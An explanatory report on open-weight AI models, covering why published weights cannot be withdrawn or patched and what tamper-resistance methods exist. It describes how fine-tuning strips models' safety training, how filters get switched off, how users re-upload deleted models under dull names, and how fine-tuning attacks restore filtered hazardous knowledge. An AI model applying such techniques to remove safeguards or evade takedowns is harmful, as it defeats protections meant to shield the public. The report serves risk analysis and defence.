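# Open-weight AI models and the loss of the power to withdraw them

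## What a developer gives up by publishing weights

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine what a model does. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and OpenAI have all published open-weight models. The best of these models are not far behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026.

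The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls open-weight releases "irreversible" (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The report reviews the evidence on AI risks and was written with advice from experts nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations. It is correct that a developer cannot take back published weights, but "irreversible" covers several different losses, some more serious than others.

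### From a file to an answer

Training runs a model through a huge number of examples and adjusts its weights to improve its outputs. The trained weights are stored in one or more files. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models, has about 117 billion weights and takes up 60.8 gibibytes. That fits on a laptop's drive. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, takes up 1.56 terabytes.

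Running a model from its weights requires no connection to the developer. A program loads the weights into memory and turns the user's text into numbers. It combines those numbers with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It then picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Running a model costs far less than making one. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips to train gpt-oss-120b, but the model can run on a single 80-gigabyte chip. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs 16 gigabytes of memory. The largest models need much more hardware. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that anyone running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on their own machines would have to spend at least $200,000 on chips alone, though they could also rent the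 machines.

Whoever holds the weights can also change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it further at a small fraction of the original cost. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts, while someone else might fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing.

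With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls or licenses, and users send requests over a network. Companies can host open-weight models too. When *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) reported the release of Kimi K3's weights, seven providers were already selling access to the model. Their customers use it much as they would use ChatGPT, but no single company holds all the copies.

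Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term for models released with their training data and code as well as their weights, so that others can replicate them. Ai2's OLMo meets this standard, but few models do. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Licences can also fall short. Kimi K3's requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million over twelve months to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The distinction matters little for withdrawal, though, because weights alone are enough to run and alter a model. A developer that keeps its data and code secret therefore loses the same powers as one that publishes everything.

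### Six powers over a hosted model

A company that hosts its own model can monitor use, suspend accounts and change filters because every request passes through its computers. It can also replace the weights, return to an earlier version or shut the model down because it holds every copy. Once the company publishes the weights, other people can download them and run the model on their own computers, where the company can do none of these things.

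Publishing weights limits a developer's ability to monitor how its model is used. A host can log requests, look for patterns of abuse and check who its customers are. When someone runs a downloaded copy, the developer doesn't see the requests and has little more than a download count. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models. OpenAI can't tell from that number what anyone did with the files.

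A host can suspend a user's account at any time, although the user may return under another name. A downloaded copy has no account to suspend. The developer may still forbid certain uses in its licence and could in principle sue over a breach, but it would first have to find out about it. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, said in a 2024 report on open weights that such restrictions "can be hard to enforce".

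A filter is a separate program that inspects a model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. The host can tighten a filter without changing the weights. Developers can publish filters alongside their weights, and a careful business will probably use them, but anyone running the model can switch them off, which Casper and colleagues describe as trivial. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss says that companies deploying the models will in some contexts have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted products.

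A company replaces the weights of a hosted model by loading a new file behind the same address. Every user gets the new model with their next request, whether they want it or not, and Solaiman and colleagues count such unannounced changes among the drawbacks of hosted access. The company can return to an earlier version the same way if it kept the old file and can still serve it. After publishing the weights, a developer can offer a corrected version or recommend an old one, but whoever holds a copy decides whether to switch.

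A host can shut down a model by no longer serving it. A developer that has published the weights can only close its own service and ask download sites to delist the files. Bengio and colleagues regard delisting as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but it doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, and past attempts to withdraw weights have failed because of those copies.

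After publishing a model's weights, Moonshot can still exercise all six powers over its own hosted service, and other firms that host the model can do the same to their own customers, but nobody can exercise any of them over every copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, describes release as moving control from the developer to the "downstream ecosystem". That is a fair description when a large hosting firm takes on a model, but it fits less well when a copy is on a private machine, because control has then moved to the machine's owner.

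A developer can also host a model first and publish its weights later, but once it has published them it cannot go back to offering only hosted access. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026, after first offering the model through apps and an API, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

### One fault, two models

Suppose two companies launch identical models on the same day. One hosts its model and the other publishes the weights. A week later, a pharmacist notices that the model gives a confident yes when asked in Portuguese whether two common medicines are safe together, even though the pair can cause internal bleeding.

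The hosting company searches its logs to see how often the question came up. That evening it adds an instruction to refer such questions to a pharmacist, and the next day it restores the previous version. It writes to the users who got the wrong answer. Some weeks later it launches a retrained model.

A company that hosts its own model can withdraw a faulty update within days. In April 2025 OpenAI completed the rollout of an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout ended on a Friday, and by Sunday the company knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host places ahead of every conversation. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took around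 24 hours. OpenAI had missed the fault before launch, even though some of its testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its control over the model allowed it to limit how long the fault lasted.

The company that published its weights has a harder time correcting the fault. It issues a warning, releases corrected weights when it has them, and asks the download site to delist the old files. Firms that host the model for paying customers may well switch within a day, and their customers are then about as safe as anyone using the hosted version. Other copies are harder to reach. A clinic runs the model it downloaded on a machine with no internet connection, and nobody there reads the developer's announcements. A start-up has fine-tuned the faulty weights into a health assistant with a different name. A hobbyist has compressed them to fit on a phone and uploaded the result.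 All three versions still have the fault, and the developer has no list of users to notify.

Openness has some advantages even here. Outside researchers can examine the published weights to look for the cause. The start-up, once it hears of the problem, can try to train the fault away without waiting for anyone. If the hosting company denied the fault or thought the repair too expensive, its users could only complain or leave.

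The fault discovered in the second week could instead be that the model is unexpectedly good at writing ransomware. The clinic and the start-up would have no reason to refuse an update, but someone who wants to write ransomware would keep the old weights because of the fault.

### Three claims inside "irreversible"

People who call a release irreversible may be making any of three claims, which are not equally true: that nobody can retrieve the copies, that nobody can correct them, or that nobody can see how people use them.

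The claim about retrieval is the strongest, because people can pass copies to one another without the publisher's involvement, and a single surviving copy can be spread again. Size makes some difference. NTIA noted that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a takedown request can be sent to an identifiable operator. There is no such operator when people run a smaller model on their own laptops.

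Anyone who holds a copy of the model can install a patched version or fine-tune the old one, so the claim about correction is false if taken literally. But the developer can no longer make them do it. Tse and colleagues point out that updates to open-weight models work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them. How much this matters depends on who holds the copies and whether they want the fix.

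After publishing a model's weights, the developer can see little of how people use it, but others can see some of that use. Hosting firms can observe their own customers, and researchers can inspect the derivatives that people post publicly. Tse and colleagues add that abuse of comparable hosted models can indirectly indicate what people do with downloaded ones, though they concede that such methods "do not close the visibility gap".

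The three losses do not always occur together. A company that hosts a model but keeps no logs could not see misuse, but it could still shut the model down. A firm that hosts someone else's published weights might see everything its customers do but be unable to stop a copy running elsewhere. An argument about publication should therefore specify which loss it concerns. If the worry is that honest users will be stuck with a faulty model, the loss is correction, and better warnings and update channels would help. Those measures would not help with retrieval, which is the loss that matters when a user wants the dangerous version.

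### What openness gives in return

Publishing weights benefits users in several ways. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to a supplier. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone with no signal. Developers can adapt a model to languages and trades that its maker neglected. Scientists can study its internal workings, which some safety research requires and hosted access usually does not allow. A business that builds on downloaded weights can keep the same version for as long as it likes, even if the supplier changes its prices, its terms or the model.

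Several of these benefits exist because the developer has given up control. The hospital's records stay private because the developer cannot monitor use. The business can rely on its version because the developer cannot replace it or shut it down. Users cannot be fully independent of a developer that can still withdraw the model. Research is a partial exception, since a developer can give vetted scientists access to weights without publishing them.

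Whether publishing weights is worth what the developer gives up depends on the model. Bengio and colleagues write that for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Tse and colleagues cite the same passage in support of openness but omit the condition about capability, which is odd because their framework is about the most capable open-weight models.

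Publishing a model's weights raises the question of who controls the model once its developer no longer can, whether the firms that host it, governments, or nobody. It also raises the question of who should decide whether to release the weights, since the decision binds people who had no part in it.

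## What happens when a developer tries to take weights back

Since 2024 Microsoft has taken down all or part of three AI models soon after publishing them, one within a few hours. Each time, other people had already copied the files and then put them back online. Copies also survived when Runway, a smaller American company, removed an image generator that people had been using for much longer. Removing a model quickly helps less than one might expect because of how the copies spread.

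### How copies multiply

Most open-weight models are on Hugging Face. Anyone who has downloaded one can upload the files to another account, which makes a mirror, or to another site such as ModelScope. They can also hand the files over on a drive or share them peer to peer, with users' computers sending pieces directly to one another. With peer-to-peer sharing, the developer has no site to ask to remove the files, and they stay available as long as the users still connected have all the pieces between them.

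Many copies are compressed, which means they store each weight less precisely. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16, for example, cuts the files to about a quarter of their size and usually makes the model slightly worse. A model that needed a data-centre chip may then run on a good home computer. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 models on Hugging Face that someone had altered to stop refusing requests, all published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed versions of them, or about 2.4 for each altered model. The ratio may be higher or lower for ordinary models.

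Most of the people who compress these models did not make them, and only 24% of the makers also redistribute. One account, mradermacher, published 36% of the compressed versions, and it takes requests from the public. Someone who regrets releasing a model can delete it from their page, but the compressed versions remain on the accounts of people they may never have dealt with. Some are also on Ollama, a separate registry from which a developer can add a model to a program with one command.

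A fine-tuned model keeps most of the original's abilities, so deleting the original does not remove them from circulation. People also make derivatives of derivatives. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two steps removed from their source.

If Alibaba wanted to withdraw one of its Qwen models, it would also have to find everything that other people had built from it. Qwen models now have the most descendants. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that 69% of the new derivatives it tracked in February 2026 came from Qwen, up from 1% in January 2024. Meta's Llama models accounted for 11%, down from a peak of 44%. The report identifies derivatives by a tag that names the parent model, so it would miss any derivative without one. It also leaves out most of the compressed versions and any model with five or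 fewer downloads. Hugging Face already had about two million models, too many to search by hand, when *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced their lines of descent.

### What a download count measures

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 leading open-weight language models. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded these models 2.04 billion times from Hugging Face, six times the total a year earlier. (Their report elsewhere gives "over 3 billion", but the lower figure matches its regional totals.) Qwen accounted for 942 million downloads and Llama for 476 million.

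gpt-oss-120b gets more than 3 million downloads a month, which is a lot for a model of its size, since about three quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand count go to models with fewer than 10 billion weights. When they compared large models with others in the same size class, they found that gpt-oss-120b was one of two with roughly 17 to 20 times the expected adoption.

Hugging Face counts requests to the address that holds a model's files, so these figures don't measure the number of people or copies. A company that tests its software automatically may fetch the same small model hundreds of times a week, and every request can add to the total. A bank that downloads a model once and installs it on a thousand machines adds only one. Cloud companies may serve customers from their own copies. The count also misses downloads from other sites and anything users pass directly to one another.

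Lambert and Brand argue that the trends are still reliable because other measures of use show the same pattern. That is reasonable for comparing Qwen with Llama, but a developer trying to withdraw a model needs to know how many copies exist and where they are. Some errors inflate the count and others reduce it, and nobody knows how large they are. There is also no estimate of how many copies are on private machines.

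### Three withdrawals by Microsoft

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, a family of language models. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve models before publication, and the board tests whether they can produce things like violent content. The team said it had "accidentally missed" this step, according to a report by The Information excerpted on Slashdot. Microsoft took the models down within hours. By then several people had downloaded them and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face, 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

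Hosting companies had copies too. OctoAI, which sold access to open-weight models, had just launched the largest WizardLM-2 model when Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI then published results from its own version of the toxicity test that Microsoft had skipped, though it had a commercial interest in a good result. Novita AI, another hosting company, has offered the same model under Microsoft's name. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because nobody had tested it, not because anyone had found it dangerous, so the case provides little evidence about harm.

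Microsoft partly withdrew VibeVoice, a speech generator that can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers and imitate a voice from a short recording. According to *VibeVoice* (2025), the company published the model on 25 August 2025 and removed the code on 5 September, after it "discovered instances" of use that went against the stated purpose. It also took down the weights of the larger of two versions, but the project page continued to link to the weights of the smaller one.

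Both versions remained easy to find. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* is a mirror that offers both, with the missing code restored from a copy other developers had kept. The weights for the larger version come from an account that uploaded them on 4 September, which AEmotion Studio says was the day before Microsoft pulled them. Others have converted the larger version to new formats. *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp* is a compressed version that ran in about 13 gigabytes of graphics memory, and *VibeVoice CoreAI* runs on Macs.

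Microsoft seems to have gained little by removing the code and leaving the smaller weights. According to AEmotion Studio, the smaller version imitates voices the same way as the larger one, only slightly less well. AEmotion Studio also assures its users that Microsoft's protections against misuse survive in the mirror. It lists request logging among them, which can't be right for copies on private machines.

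The most recent case is Mage-Flow, a small image generator that Microsoft released in July 2026. ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026) reported the release on 22 July. Around the end of the month Microsoft removed the weights from Hugging Face. Daily News' *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* reported that the official pages now led to errors, while other people's conversions to three formats were still up. An account called SceneWorks had posted a full 17.5-gigabyte copy. Microsoft left the code on GitHub, whereas with VibeVoice it had removed the code and left some of the weights.

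Another copy of Mage-Flow came from M-vdBerg, a Hugging Face user who had downloaded the weights on about 30 July. In *Mage-Flow*, M-vdBerg describes the copy as unmodified and does not explain Microsoft's decision. The line that should identify the official version is an unfilled template. M-vdBerg supplies checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, so users can confirm that the files arrived intact. The model is still available, but with Microsoft's originals gone, it is much harder to confirm that M-vdBerg's files match them, so users have to trust M-vdBerg.

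### A late removal, and one that left the weights alone

Runway removed its model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, much later in the model's life. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported that LAION-5B, a huge index of online images, contained links to images of child sexual abuse. Developers had used LAION-5B to train popular image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model with few filters. David Thiel, who wrote the report, wanted legitimate sites to stop offering that model. Fortune (2023) wrote that his proposal would leave it only in the darkest corners of the internet.

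Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Runway took it down in late August 2024 and called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. In IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), AI safety experts who had been asking companies about the model suggested that their questions had prompted the removal. The timing supports this explanation, since one researcher had written to Runway only days earlier, but Runway never confirmed it.

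IEEE Spectrum reported more than 6 million downloads of the model from Hugging Face in the month before its removal. Afterward, the model was still available on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, along with hundreds of its derivatives. Civitai said it would take the model down only if there was evidence of misuse. Mirrors also appeared on Hugging Face. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, posted with one mirror by the user flishh, describes that mirror as a copy of the deprecated original.

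Google removed Gemma, its family of open-weight models, from AI Studio in 2025 but never tried to withdraw the weights. AI Studio is a website where developers can try Google's models. Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained that Gemma invented criminal allegations against her. On 31 October Google said it would remove Gemma from the site "to prevent confusion", because people who were not developers had been asking it factual questions. Developers could still use the model through Google's API, VentureBeat reported. They could also still download the weights, according to *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*.

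Senator Marsha Blackburn was not satisfied. *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), from her office, quotes her letter to Google's chief executive, in which she wrote that the model "has not been contained" because developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She was right about that, since removing Gemma from AI Studio did not affect copies in other developers' products. But she also told Google to shut its models down completely until it could control them, which Google could do only for the models and services it hosts. She wrote, without giving a source, that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma. If that figure counts downloads, the number of people is probably much lower.

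### What a licence can take back

A developer that cannot delete the copies usually cannot make them illegal to use either, because of the licence it chose. Microsoft released both VibeVoice and Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, which lets anyone who obtains a copy use it, change it and pass it on. The MIT licence has no clause for cancelling that permission. The Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, explicitly makes its copyright permission "irrevocable".

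People who re-upload withdrawn models rely on the original licence still being valid. AEmotion Studio maintains that the MIT licence still covers the VibeVoice weights, despite Microsoft's changes to its own page. Whoever uploaded *VibeVoice 7B* takes the same view and invites any rights holder who disagrees to send Hugging Face a copyright complaint. A court might conceivably side with the developer, since the MIT licence doesn't say that its permission is permanent. But the developer would have to argue that people had infringed its rights by doing what it had permitted.

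Asking politely may work better. M-vdBerg promises to remove the Mage-Flow mirror if someone with rights to the model objects, and other hobbyists may well do the same. Removing the mirror would still leave any copies taken from it, and Hugging Face does not count those copies.

Some licences, such as Meta's for Llama 3.1, let the developer terminate them when a user breaks the terms. A Llama 3.1 user whose licence is terminated must delete the model. Developers are moving towards licences with more conditions, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that downloads had shifted from models with few restrictions on use to models with acceptable-use policies. These conditions give a developer grounds to act against someone who misuses a model. They help less when a developer has changed its mind, because a user who has kept to the terms hasn't given it a reason to terminate.

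Even when a developer can end a licence, it can enforce that only against people it can identify. Moonshot can reasonably expect a large hosting company to honour the terms of Kimi K3, because the company has a public address, customers and something to lose in court. A fraudster with a copy on a laptop has none of these, and someone willing to commit fraud is unlikely to worry about breaching a licence.

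### Fewer users, but which ones?

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, writes in *Beyond the binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". This is true of the files themselves. But a file that nobody opens does no harm, and most people use whatever is newest and easiest to get. A developer could therefore accept that its weights will always exist somewhere and still expect most people to stop using them over time once they are delisted.

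In January 2025, Meta's models handled 37.4% of the open-model traffic in data that Lambert and Brand obtained from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. A year later, their recorded share was zero. Users had moved to newer models, mostly Chinese ones, although nobody had withdrawn Llama. The true share may have been above zero, because OpenRouter supplied data only for each month's ten most-used open models, but the fall was still very large.

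Developers choose models for convenience as well as quality. 10a Labs looked at 1,643 applications on GitHub that use models altered to remove their refusals. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth began when Ollama became easy to use, several months before a new tool sharply increased the supply of altered models. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while 14% refer to direct downloads from Hugging Face. If developers mostly use models they can download with one command, removing a model from a popular registry should deter many of them. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026), which examined how software projects change the models they rely on, also found that changes to access policies lead developers to switch models.

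The supply of copies is also more concentrated than one would expect from the number of mirrors. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed versions that 10a Labs found. One of them, Triangle104, had posted 936, and its profile and models have since disappeared from Hugging Face. Some surviving copies get very few downloads. The user Vladiussion posted a copy of a copy of the larger VibeVoice model as *VibeVoice*, and its page showed three downloads in a month.

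A developer that discovers a serious fault in a model should delist it, even though copies will survive. Casper and colleagues stress that release is irreversible, but they accept that ending a service can make a model much less accessible. Reduced access does not show that a delisted or outdated model is effectively gone.

A model can fall out of use in one place while staying in use in another. As Llama was dropping out of OpenRouter's top ten, its total downloads rose from about 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026. Automated requests make up an unknown share of that increase, and Lambert and Brand stopped filtering out suspicious spikes after July 2025, but it is unlikely that all of the increase was automated. People run small Llama models on their own computers, and OpenRouter's figures don't include that use.

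The larger problem is that the people who stop using a model differ from those who keep using it. Most leave because something better or more convenient has come along. Someone who wants a model for a purpose that hosted services refuse has much less reason to leave, because a hosted model that makes better images would still refuse the request. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. These users may eventually move to a newer open-weight model, but then removing the old one would have achieved little.

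Determined users also work together to keep deleted models available. After Civitai deleted models that generate images of real people, users re-uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported. They gave the files dull names such as "Test model" so that nobody would find them by searching for a celebrity. A separate website lets people look up a deleted model by its old address or its SHA-256 hash, a code calculated from the file's contents, and links to the new copies. A download site could use the same hashes to block exact copies, but it would miss compressed and converted versions because any change to a file produces a different hash.

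Whether delisting a model is enough depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose that 100,000 people use a model and 50 of them use it for fraud. The developer delists it, better models appear, and a year later only 1,000 people still use it, including 40 of the fraudsters. The danger from bad medical advice has fallen by about 99%, since it depends on how many people ask for advice, but the danger of fraud has fallen by only a fifth. The developer's download count would show the same steep decline in both cases.

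## Why fixes do not reach published copies, and what can be built in beforehand

A developer that finds a fault in a published model can usually make a corrected version, but publishing it doesn't change the copies people already have. Some holders will never install the new version, and some will avoid it on purpose. Protection against those holders has to be built into the weights before release, and so far nobody has found a method that reliably works.

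### A patch that each holder must install

Makers of ordinary software can get rid of a faulty version in two ways. They can push an update, as Google does with its Chrome browser, which downloads most fixes automatically. They can also make the old version useless. A bank can refuse connections from an outdated copy of its app, and a game company can make players update before they log in.

Neither automatic updates nor blocking old versions works on an open-weight model. The weights contain no code that could check for updates, and the model doesn't depend on an outside service that could block an old version. The program that runs the weights may well update itself, but it will still load whatever file the user gives it.

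Ordinary software often goes unpatched too. Microsoft published a fix for the Windows flaw behind the WannaCry ransomware two months before the attack in May 2017, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Those organisations were the victims, however, and had good reason to want the fix, unlike someone who keeps an old model because it is good at writing ransomware.

Even users who want a corrected model have to download it (1.56 terabytes for Kimi K3) and check that it still works for their purposes, since the new weights may change other behavior besides the fault.

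Correcting a base model doesn't correct the models already derived from it. The start-up that turned the faulty medical model into a health assistant has its own weights, which the developer's new file doesn't change. To get the fix, it would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected weights and test the product again. Tse and colleagues warn that when a large share of applications are built on a few base models, one unresolved flaw can cause many of those applications to fail at once.

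A fix may not last even if the start-up installs it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened a model's safety training. The start-up could install the corrected weights, fine-tune them on its product's vocabulary, and partly undo the fix without noticing.

A corrected version is still worth publishing. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, rates the available measures in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. It suggests that, besides delisting a harmful model, developers can replace it with a safer one so that the old model becomes obsolete sooner.

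### Repairing a copy without the developer

Anyone who holds the weights can also repair them without waiting for the developer. Suppose the developer of the medical model has gone bankrupt or decided that Portuguese answers are not a priority. A hospital in Lisbon could fine-tune its copy on correct answers, have its pharmacists check the result, and share the repaired weights with every other hospital in the country.

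Security teams benefit similarly because they can adapt an open-weight model on their own computers during an attack. Tse and colleagues say this makes their response faster and less dependent on a few providers. They also report the argument that people find and patch flaws sooner when a model is open, but add that this depends on whether anyone has the skills and coordination to act on the findings.

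For ordinary faults, local repair may sometimes make up for the loss of a central patch, especially when the developer is slow or indifferent. It helps a small clinic with no engineers less, and fine-tuning the largest models takes expensive hardware. A host's single correction protects even customers who never learn there was a problem, whereas the repair in Lisbon protects only those who install it.

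Local repair also depends on the holder seeing the behaviour as a fault. If some holders want a dangerous ability, the developer has to keep it out of the weights or make it hard to bring back.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it processes a vast amount of text. A developer can filter that text so that the model never learns, for example, how to handle dangerous viruses. Someone who wants the model to have that knowledge then has to teach it, which should be harder than uncovering something the model already knows.

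In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, one on the full dataset and others on filtered versions. The filter first searched every document for listed terms such as "pathogen", and about 8% contained at least two. The stricter version dropped all of these documents. In the last part of training, the milder version passed them to a small classifier that judged whether they were really about the unwanted topics. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

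The team then asked the models biology questions that are harmless in themselves but close to what a bioweapon maker would need to know. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, when guessing should score 25%. So the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the models couldn't compare the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

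O'Brien and colleagues next tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text) from relevant papers. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only after pretraining. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, which matters for users like the start-up, who don't want to remove a safeguard.

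These are the best results for any safeguard that stays inside the weights, but the models were small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. Casper and colleagues write that it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. The attack was also modest, taking about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and a well-funded group could afford far more.

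A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the summary of a relevant paper with each question, the filtered models answered well. They point out that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model. This is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less convincing for a long project. Casper and colleagues note that human experts find answers on the web more effectively than novices do, and a model trained on the subject may have the same advantage over one that was not. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

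O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing true biology with false biology, reasoning that a misinformed model would be even harder to teach than an ignorant one. The approach failed, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the documents resembled real biology enough to help with guessing.

OpenAI got a less encouraging result from a weaker filter. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) report that the company filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous content and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They found no clear difference on biology tests between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a similarly capable hosted OpenAI model trained on the full amount. Halving a dataset may do little if the remaining half contains most of the same facts. The two models also differ in other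 ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the missing data.

Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works may depend on details that developers rarely publish. From the experiments so far, they think it works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. Hacking is a difficult case because attacking a program takes much the same knowledge as defending it.

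### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to remove hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro before it published the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed during development that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data it used midway through training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That seems true of the general data but too charitable about the reinforcement learning, where the model practised security tasks.

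The company then measured the difference on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code and a hint, and has three attempts to produce a working attack. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
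| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts therefore erased about a sixth of the new model's gain over the old one and moved the new model from above DeepSeek's to below it. Few developers publish a comparison of the same model with and without a safeguard, and Moonshot deserves credit for publishing one, even though the result is not very flattering.

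Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). A model that can hack still meets this rule if it is less capable than the best hosted models, so a small reduction in its hacking ability can be enough. But the rule permits more dangerous weights as the best hosted models improve, and hosted models have safeguards that a downloaded copy lacks.

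AISI tested the published model in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On three new cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the frontier of hosted models in June 2026. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the hardest range. AISI found that open-weight models still trailed hosted ones on such tasks by broadly the four to seven months it had estimated in July. So Moonshot seems to have kept to its rule and still published a very capable hacking model. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had been much further behind. In results published by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

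Moonshot's figures compare two models as the company trained them, so they don't measure how much of the missing skill someone else could restore by altering the weights. O'Brien and colleagues filtered pretraining data from the start, but Moonshot made its cuts later in training. If K3.1 Pro shares a base with Kimi K3, as Maier infers, it would have kept whatever K3 learned in pretraining.

Moonshot also argues that open-weight models help more organisations secure their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. This argument is in some tension with the cuts, because defenders also write working attacks to find out which flaws are serious. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, doubts that open access favours defenders at present, because an attacker needs to succeed on only one of the routes a defender has to guard.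 But an attacker can also choose another model, such as DeepSeek's, while the owner of a neglected system may have no other help. Moonshot's test can't show whether attackers or defenders lose more from the cuts.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Filtering has to happen before or during training. A developer with a finished model can instead try to suppress a dangerous ability and make the suppression hard to reverse. Some methods train the model to refuse and then simulate attempts to undo the refusal. Others try to remove its knowledge of a subject. Circuit breaking, one of the better-known methods, trains a model so that harmful material disrupts its internal calculations and other material does not.

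O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their unfiltered model and found that, on ordinary tests, it suppressed the unwanted biology knowledge about as well as filtering did. It was better than filtering at stopping the model from using dangerous information that somebody had supplied. But the protection quickly failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the broadest protection, but no combination of defenses withstood the researchers' combined attacks.

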